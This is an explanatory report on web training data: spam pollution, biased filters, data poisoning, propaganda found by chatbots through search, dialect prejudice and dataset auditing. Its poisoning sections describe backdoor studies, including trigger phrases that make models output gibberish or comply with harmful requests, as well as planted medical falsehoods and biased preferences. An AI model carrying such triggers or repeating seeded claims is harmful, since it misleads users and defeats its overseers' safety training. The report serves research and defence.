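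The researchers ran a web search for each token and trained a language model to classify the token from the results as ordinary content or one of five kinds of pollution: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and meaningless fragments. On a test set, the model agreed with human experts 97% of the time. The table shows the results for each year's February release of Common Crawl.

| Share of longer Chinese tokens | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
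|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollution | 35% | 62% | 63% | 35% | 38% | 80% |
| Adult content | 25% | 55% | 56% | 28% | 31% | 69% |
| Gambling | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

For these figures, the audit counted tokens rather than pages, and only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most Chinese words have one or two, so stock phrases count heavily, and a page of pornographic links may contain far more of them than a page of ordinary prose. The audit also defines pollution broadly enough to include the name of a popular video game. It covers only one crawl a year, so the jump in 2026 could be a trend or an unusual crawl.

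Pollution also varied among 11 open Chinese corpora, from 0.5% in WuDao to 25% in mC4 and 83% in OSCAR. The five cleanest, all below 1%, came from projects that had collected or filtered Chinese text with particular care. Stricter cleaning of the ChineseWebText corpus cut pollution from 2.35% to 0.50%, but adult content stayed at 0.05%. About 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora, so a blocklist based on one corpus would miss most of the spam phrases in another.

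The method is less suited to English, where a tokenizer mostly finds single words such as "casino" and not the phrases around them.

### When filters confuse mention with abuse

Filters also remove harmless text. C4's developers dropped every page that contained even one word from a list of obscene terms, whether the writer was insulting someone, quoting an insult, teaching sex education or using a reclaimed slur. Dodge and colleagues found that this rule disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

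The rule removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as those that stayed. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a memoir is more likely to be removed than an advert.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited two word lists and two classifiers that filter training data, as well as three guardrails, which are models that check for harmful text while a chatbot is in use. They collected sentences that mention people's gender or origin from English pages in Common Crawl. The next table shows the share of these sentences that each system flagged, counting only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

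| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of sexual terms (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The other word list, Hatebase, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%) because it includes no slurs for transgender people. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4%. The higher rate may reflect a batch of similar pages.

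This audit compared only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which creates a selection problem. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 10 in every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 10 in every 1,000 about cisgender people, and the other filters flag a further 3 and 10 respectively. The list would then have flagged 77% of the compared sentences about transgender people (10 of 13) and 50% of those about cisgender people (10 of 20). That is close to the gap in the table, even though the list flags sentences about both groups at the same rate. The table therefore can't show how much more often a filter would remove text about transgender people from a whole crawl. The C4 result is better evidence that word lists remove more text about some groups, because it comes from comparing a corpus with and without the list.

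Two students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. One classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. These percentages probably overstate the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences that the filters and guardrails classified differently. The students also disagreed about 15% of the time. The filters also missed harmful text. In a separate set of about 257,000 sentences that all four filters had passed, MD-Judge classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning to a group.

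### People who were already missing

Filters remove writing by many people who already had little text on the web. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that a minority of users produce most web content, and that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are overrepresented in that minority. Quality filters can widen this gap. Developers have trained some to recognize text that resembles Wikipedia or other approved pages, and these filters tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

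In a hypothetical example, people in one region make up 10% of a model's future users but write only 2% of the pages in a crawl. If a quality filter keeps 20% of their pages and 40% of everyone else's, their share of the corpus falls to about 1%. Crawling ten times as many pages in the same proportions would not change that share.

Language detection can also remove writing in English dialects, because a detector may assign a lower probability of being English to text unlike its training data. C4 kept a page only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was in English. The cutoff in *CuraWeb* is 50%, which should remove less dialect writing but let in more text in other languages.

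A bail dataset includes a file but no outcome for each jailed defendant, so researchers can at least count the missing population. A finished web corpus doesn't record the pages that a filter removed, so an auditor needs the unfiltered crawl or a copy of the filter to find out whose writing is missing.

Developers can also filter less in languages where their tools are poor. According to Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, the Apertus team ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages and left text in low-resource languages (those with little digital text) unchanged. This prevents poor filters from removing harmless text in those languages, but it also leaves in any abuse their web pages contain.

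### How much should developers filter?

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strict filter used a word list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main corpus. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the topic, with no loss of other abilities. They also resisted further training meant to restore that knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

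For the last stage of training, the researchers tried a gentler filter, in which a classifier reviewed the documents that the word list had flagged. It cleared nearly half of them, which suggests that the word list alone removed many harmless scientific documents.

The evidence on toxicity is more mixed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal signals away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction error means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

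| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| With 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse, but it made steering much more effective. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so correcting for toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model can represent toxicity separately.

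The benefit depended on the method of correction. Adding 4chan text made little difference under ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, which reduced toxicity to 39.3 without it and 37.6 with it. Under steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan supplied more than 10% of the text. More importantly, the study is weak evidence about whether to use a milder filter on ordinary web text. The researchers added posts from an abusive forum to a corpus that had already lost pages to a word list, and they did not test restoring those pages.

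To reconcile the two sets of findings, O'Brien and colleagues propose that knowledge of how to do something dangerous comes from a small number of documents, so removing them keeps a model from learning it. They suggest that toxicity is different because it is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, support this distinction with experiments that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which they either hid from the model or did not train it to predict. When they hid the tokens from their largest model, a model trained on unfiltered text could match its medical ability with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed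 whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. The filtered models kept their other abilities, apart from a slight loss in biology.

The filtered model was also easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to recognize unfamiliar material to refuse it. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because its words also appear in harmless text.

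Token filtering could let developers remove a slur from a memoir and keep the rest, but they would still need a classifier that can distinguish quotation from abuse. In the medical experiment, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A model could lose knowledge of sexual health in the same way if a word list removes most pages about it.

### Openly licensed corpora

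A more selective approach is to build a corpus from known collections. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gathered about 2 trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text, including government and legal documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, computer code and some web pages. Most documents come with a source address and licence, which makes the corpus easier to audit than a crawl.

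The main drawback of Common Corpus is its size. Recent models with published token counts were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Common Corpus could supply only about 6% to 14% of that. It is still larger than two similar English collections, Common Pile and KL3M, which have 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens. Two small models trained on Common Corpus performed about as well as others of their size, but this does not show that it would be enough for a leading model.

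Common Corpus covers different text from a web crawl, but not always a broader range. It has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. The researchers found that less than 2% of pages from the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb overlapped with Common Corpus, so it could add a lot to a crawl. But many of its books date from the 19th century or earlier, when far fewer people could publish, and its newer text comes largely from governments and scientists. People who are missing from the web may be missing here too. The researchers also had to correct scanning errors and filter old texts for toxicity, which still required deciding what counts as abuse.

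Ordinary crawls are becoming more selective as well. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, and that the restrictions disproportionately affect the best-maintained sources. Developers who respect those terms will lose many carefully edited sites, while spam sites have little reason to keep crawlers out.

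## Web text: how falsehood and prejudice reach a model's answers

A language model can learn a falsehood from web text during pretraining. A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood from pages it finds when it searches the web for an answer. Falsehoods from search are easier to fix, because a developer can block a bad site from the results within a day, while a claim learned in training stays in the model until further training changes it. Prejudice is harder to trace to particular pages, because a model can absorb it from millions of ordinary sentences that nobody wrote to deceive.

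### Medical falsehoods in training data

Data poisoning means adding text to a corpus to make a model trained on it behave wrongly. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public training corpus, with false medical articles written by AI, and trained models on the result. Reviewers with clinical training then judged the models' writing without knowing which model had produced it.

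According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical content. The largest model had 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 100 billion tokens. One million tokens of vaccine misinformation raised its harmful output by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning from those test scores.

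The experiment showed that the models wrote more harmful text. Harm to patients is an inference, since no doctor or patient used the models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, rightly concludes only that such models "could compromise patient safety".

The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's statements with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. This is a useful safeguard, but it checks only what the model writes and leaves the model itself unchanged. It also can't verify claims about relationships missing from the database.

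### How many documents it takes

The medical study measured the amount of poisoned text as a share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size.

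The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A larger corpus therefore did not protect a model by diluting the documents. For a modern model, measuring the dose as a share of the corpus gives a much larger estimate than measuring it as a number of documents. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, more than 350 times as much text as the 250 documents.

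This doesn't mean that 250 false articles could change a model's answers about vaccines. Ordinary text contains little or nothing about what should follow an unusual trigger phrase, but it contains a great deal of accurate writing that contradicts a false medical claim. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, describes the gibberish as low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

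Souly and colleagues produced a more harmful behaviour by poisoning fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on chosen examples. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an outsider would find fine-tuning data harder to reach than the open web. The researchers did not test whether behaviour learned in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

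The share of bad text does affect a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the training text and found that prediction on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

### Whether outsiders' text survives

Poisoned text has no effect if crawlers or data filters remove it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text from outsiders, such as readers' comments, would get through. Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a recent crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of the added text survived extraction from the page, and 5.5% of the pages with that text then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that 0.13% of crawled pages would carry such text into the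 training data.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern corpus. The comparison is a little misleading, because such text would reach 0.13% of a corpus only if somebody had tried to add it to every page in the crawl. The researchers added nothing to real websites, so the estimate also doesn't account for moderators or protections against bots. It uses one set of filters, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

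They then tested the effect on models by adding text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The table shows how many percentage points this shifted the models' preference towards the favoured company in new comparisons, relative to a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model size and share of poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
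|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million parameters, 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Ordinary instruction tuning, which used none of the poisoned text, removed most of the shift in the larger model. The remaining two or three points could be noise, since the test used only 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. The study shows that a model can pick up a biased preference and that later training can mostly hide or remove it. But the models were very small by current standards, so the claim that propaganda could sway a leading chatbot this way is still an inference.

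### When the answer is right and the decision is wrong

Auditors usually test for a learned falsehood by asking about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that this can miss much of the damage. They further trained eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average.

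In a game, the models then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used only those answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because conflicting answers often led the rule to a third city.

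After training on the correct facts, one of the models again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons when tested directly. But in the game it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. In this experiment the false statements had replaced the true ones. When they appeared alongside true statements, as they usually would on the web, the corrected model scored 82.7%, so the 10.8% score is probably a worst case.

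A second experiment used real misinformation. Facebook posts during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

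Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. When the posts gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the model's answers still claimed arson arrests. None did when the posts gave the wrong number but accurately described the charges. A fact-checker that looked only for the figure 183 would therefore miss many of the false accounts. The posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, a much larger share than in the pretraining studies, so the result is better evidence of what a model retains than of how often this happens.

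### Propaganda that chatbots find by searching

When a chatbot searches the web, a false page can affect its answer even if the page was never in the training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, argues that for tools that retrieve documents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A page without hidden instructions can also lead to a wrong answer if the chatbot treats its false claims as true.

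Most public concern has been about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. NewsGuard suggested that the network was really aimed at AI systems, a tactic now called LLM grooming. Some developers have responded by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model trained without the network's sites.

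Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever exists. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Almost all the citations came in answers about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories, and hardly any in answers about widely debunked claims.

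They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's figures, which count debunked claims separately. The other two are fair, and later audits show how much the choice of questions matters.

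| Audit | Answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Known false claims, mostly obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | The war in Ukraine, neutral and slanted | 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet | About one in six supported the claims |
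| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

The second audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), found that the wording of a question also mattered. Answers cited a Russian state source 11% of the time when the question was neutral and 24% of the time when it demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the whole audit came from the Pravda network. The 18% can't be compared directly with the other results because citing a source is not the same as endorsing it.

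InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes an audit of five models by Demos, a British think tank. The models directly refuted the claims in 52% of answers and used them without naming their source in another 31%. The highest figure comes from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they had little reliable coverage.

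These results are compatible. Suppose that 1% of users' questions about the war fall into a data void, where a chatbot repeats a false claim 70% of the time, and that it repeats one in 2% of its answers to all other questions. Its overall rate would be 2.7%, but an audit that covered only data voids would report 70%. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, criticize earlier audits for using too few models and questions. Their larger study, published in December 2026, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

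Data voids don't rule out manipulation either, because a propagandist can create one by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that some failures are accidental and others result from deliberate seeding. The audits tested chatbots as the public uses them, so they can't separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. Running the same questions with search switched off would help distinguish the two. If the false answers disappeared, developers could concentrate on which sites their search tools treat as reliable, and news organizations could fill some of the gaps with reliable reporting.

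### Prejudice about dialect

A model can learn that people look down on a way of speaking without anyone putting propaganda in its training data. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave the models short texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, some in pairs with the same meaning, and never mentioned the speaker's race.

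In one experiment, language models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime, given only something the person had said. On average, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard variety. In another, the person had committed murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of the standard variety. Since the texts had no bearing on guilt, the gaps are good evidence that dialect itself affected the outcome. However, no court made decisions this way, and a real case file would contain much more than a sentence of speech.

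When asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 mostly produced favourable adjectives, but its judgements of people who used African American English were strongly negative. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' open stereotypes but not the hidden ones. A likely reason is that a human rater can recognize an insult in a single answer, but can detect prejudice about dialect only by comparing answers to two versions of the same text.

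Those models are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in newer models when it compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. In this study, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it dialect text. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race without extending the same care to region or class. Neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 would behave in the trial experiment.

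### Language models as risk predictors

A language model can produce a risk score without training on local records. The user describes a person and asks how likely an outcome is. The model answers from patterns in its web text and later training. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 on three standard datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS file. The researchers turned each row into a written description and asked the model to predict the outcome, which for COMPAS was rearrest. Overall, the model's results differed more between social groups than those of conventional models trained on the same data. Showing it examples or fine-tuning it on the data reduced the gaps only moderately. Because the COMPAS labels are arrests, the study can't show which model would have predicted crime more fairly.

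Calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match actual rates, is a separate problem. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on five tasks built from US census data, such as predicting whether a person has a high income. The models ranked people fairly well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Models that had only been pretrained were too unsure, while instruction-tuned models were too confident. If 30% of people with a certain description have an outcome, an overconfident model might put the risk at 5%, because "no" is the better single guess. Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf's experiment, but it made this fault worse. Asking the tuned models to state a probability in words, instead of choosing from a list of answers, improved calibration substantially.

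In medicine, a model can also repeat a rule that doctors have abandoned. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. All four sometimes gave answers based on discredited ideas about race, including formulas that adjust estimates of kidney function for Black patients. One widely used formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. An estimate of 55 would become 64, above the threshold of 60 that doctors use in diagnosing chronic kidney disease, so the patient might miss treatment. Specialists replaced the formula in 2021, but older textbooks and web pages still contain it. A filter for medical misinformation might well keep those pages, because they accurately described standard practice at the time.

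A hospital or court could correct a language model's probabilities by comparing them with its own past cases. But those cases would have the same problem of selective labels as the data behind any other risk score.

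## Methods for auditing a dataset

A dataset audit checks whether a training dataset's people, labels and content suit its planned use. An auditor can trace how people enter and leave the data, compare those who remain with the target population, test the label, model who has a recorded outcome, and calculate how far the missing outcomes could change the conclusions.

### Tracing people into and out of the data

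An auditor can count how many people drop out of a dataset at each stage and record which rule or decision removed them. Suppose a county plans to train a score that predicts missed court dates, and its court calendar lists 1,100 defendants. The county cannot match 100 of them to a criminal-history file, so 1,000 enter the dataset. Judges jailed 400 of these, which leaves 600 who could miss a court date. The 100 unmatched defendants are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the dataset. If matching fails mostly for names with several spellings, the dataset may be missing much of one ethnic group.

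The auditor should also check whether any rule for keeping people in the dataset depends on the outcome. Counting outcomes by month of entry is a quick way to do this. Such a count would have exposed the fault in ProPublica's COMPAS file, where everyone scored after 1 April 2014 was a recidivist.

### Comparing the data with the target population

The right benchmark depends on who will be scored. Courts use bail scores for people who have been arrested, so the court calendar is a better benchmark than the census. For a score used to select residents for a health check, a census or large survey is more suitable.

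The auditor divides each group's share of the data by its share of the target population. If people over 65 make up 12% of residents but 6% of 1,000 patient records, the ratio is 0.5. In a random sample of that size, chance would rarely move the share by more than two percentage points, so a six-point gap means older people are being systematically missed. The auditor also checks combinations of traits, because data with enough women and enough older people can still include very few older women.

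A ratio close to 1 is only mildly reassuring, since the older people in the records may be those well enough to travel to a clinic. Surveys also have gaps, and national rates can hide local differences, as they may have for drug use in Oakland. There is no census for web text, so auditors search the text itself.

### Testing the label

Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that nobody can fully observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from outcomes that are hard to collect, such as detailed health needs. An auditor can measure the second kind for a random sample and compare the results with the label, much as researchers compared hospital spending with illness.

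Suppose doctors examine 2,000 randomly chosen people in each of two districts and find 200 with diabetes in each. Medical records show the diagnosis for 160 of the 200 in the first district and 120 in the second, so the records miss twice as many cases in the second. The sample must include people without a recorded diagnosis, because examining only people with one would reveal false diagnoses but no missed ones.

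Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether a conclusion about an unobservable outcome holds for several proxy labels and under different assumptions about how each proxy relates to the real outcome. Agreement between proxies is most convincing when they have different faults. Arrests and convictions share many faults because both usually start with the police, so missed court hearings are a more independent check.

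### Reweighting, and when it fails

The auditor next models who has an outcome. In the county's data, this depends heavily on a defendant's record.

| | Clean record | Long record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Released, so outcome known | 450 (90%) | 150 (30%) | 600 (60%) |
| Missed court | 45 (10%) | 75 (50%) | 120 (20%) |

The 20% failure rate is too low for the whole group because most of the people released had clean records. As in the correction for Oakland's patrols, reweighting divides each count by the chance of being observed. The 45 failures among defendants with clean records become 45/0.9 = 50, and the 75 among those with long records become 75/0.3 = 250. The total is then 300 failures among 1,000 defendants, or 30%.

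Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 450 for these 600 defendants. If judges released only one in 100 defendants of some type, the estimate for that type would depend on what one person did.

Weighting cannot account for people who had no chance of being observed. Suppose 100 of the 500 defendants with long records had previously fled, and judges jailed all 100. The 150 released defendants then represent only the other 400, who would have about 200 failures. Adding the 50 from the clean-record group gives 250 failures among 900 defendants. The data cannot show how many of the remaining 100 would fail, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. An analyst whose file recorded only "long record", and not past flight, would report 30% without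 noticing the problem.

Reweighting also fails if judges relied on useful information missing from the file, such as interviews and unlogged history. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* calls these "soft information". An auditor can ask decision-makers what they look at and check whether the file includes it.

### How far the missing outcomes could move the answer

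Both the 20% and 30% estimates depend on a guess about the 400 jailed defendants. The raw figure assumes that 20% of them would have missed court, and the reweighted one assumes 45%. To see what the data show without such a guess, let m be the unknown failure rate among the 40% without outcomes. Then

overall rate = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × m = 12% + 0.4m

The overall rate is 12% if none of the people without outcomes would have failed and 52% if all of them would have. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of people have no outcome. As *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows, narrowing this range requires further information or assumptions. A larger sample would not narrow it because, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out, new cases bring new missing outcomes. Including the 100 unmatched defendants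 would widen the range to between 11% and 56%.

Assumptions about the 40% can narrow the range.

| Assumption about people without outcomes | Their failure rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 12–52% |
| At least as likely to fail as those with outcomes | 20–100% | 20–52% |
| At least as likely, and at most twice as likely | 20–40% | 20–28% |
| Equally likely | 20% | 20% |

The range of 20% to 28% excludes the reweighted estimate of 30% because it doesn't account for judges having jailed most defendants with long records. Applying the same assumption separately to each kind of record gives a range of 30% to 48%. Rambachan and colleagues developed methods for setting limits this way, which let the possible gap between observed and unobserved people vary with their recorded traits.

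An auditor can also start with a conclusion and ask what would overturn it. If the county says that fewer than 40% of defendants would miss court, that is true unless at least 70% of those without outcomes would have missed it. Rambachan and colleagues used the same approach for an Australian bank whose credit score seemed more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They calculated how different applicants without outcomes would have to be from those with outcomes for the gap to disappear. Someone who knows the bank can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

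Wide ranges are unpopular. The economist Charles Manski calls the temptation to make strong assumptions to reach a definite answer "the lure of incredible certitude." A county can still make a decision with a range. Suppose a reminder service is worth its cost only if more than 30% of defendants would otherwise miss court. If the true rate is between 12% and 52%, the county could be wrong by up to 22 points by rejecting the service and up to 18 by buying it. A rule called minimax regret chooses the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller, so the county would buy the service.

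The best way to narrow the range is to collect some of the missing outcomes. A clinic that has lost touch with 40% of its patients could trace a random 100 of them. If 35 of those 100 had relapsed, compared with 20% of the patients it followed, the overall rate would be about 26%, give or take four percentage points. A court cannot do this for people it keeps in jail. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to spend a limited follow-up budget when the concern is extreme losses, starting with the cases where each dollar removes the most uncertainty.

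### Datasheets and similar forms

These checks would be quicker if developers recorded how they built their data. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this, called a datasheet. Developers use it to record why they created the dataset, how they chose the people in it, what is missing, where the labels came from and which uses would be unsuitable. Dataset cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models, serve a similar purpose, as does TRIPOD+AI, a set of reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models.

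Developers often leave these forms incomplete. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text. Auditors of Catalonia's RisCanvi could not find a record of which data the developers had used.

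It is less clear whether people use the forms that developers do complete. The continued use of ProPublica's faulty COMPAS file suggests that later users do not always act on a published warning.

### What reviewers found in violence prediction

In a 2025 review of machine-learning models that predict violence, Kozhevnikova and colleagues used PROBAST, a checklist covering a study's participants, inputs, outcomes and analysis. They rated 31 of the 38 papers (81.6%) at high risk of bias. Here bias means that a study's methods could make its results misleading, whether or not the model treats any group unfairly.

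The most common faults were in the analysis. Under the guidelines, a complex model should have more than 20 recorded events, such as violent offences, for each input. Only six of the 40 models met that standard. Twenty had fewer than ten events per input, which makes it easy for a model to learn quirks of its training data. One Austrian model had 37 inputs and 46 events. Researchers also rarely reported calibration or tested their models on outside data.

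Eight studies did not describe how they chose people, so they may have included too many who became violent. In six studies, an input might have been part of the definition of the outcome, which would make prediction look easier than it is.

Only one study carried out every procedure the reviewers required. One of its models ranked people correctly 85% of the time on the original data but 69% of the time in another area. The many models that nobody has tested elsewhere may also perform worse in new areas.

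The 81.6% figure is partly due to a strict rule, because a fault in one area was enough for a high-risk rating. But the faults were basic, and the reviewers did not recommend any of the models for use. Even a model that passed the checklist could have learned from arrest records that leave out most violent offences.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act will make parts of such an audit compulsory for high-risk systems, which include tools that help police assess a person's risk of reoffending. The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires training data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure, identify gaps and examine likely biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs.

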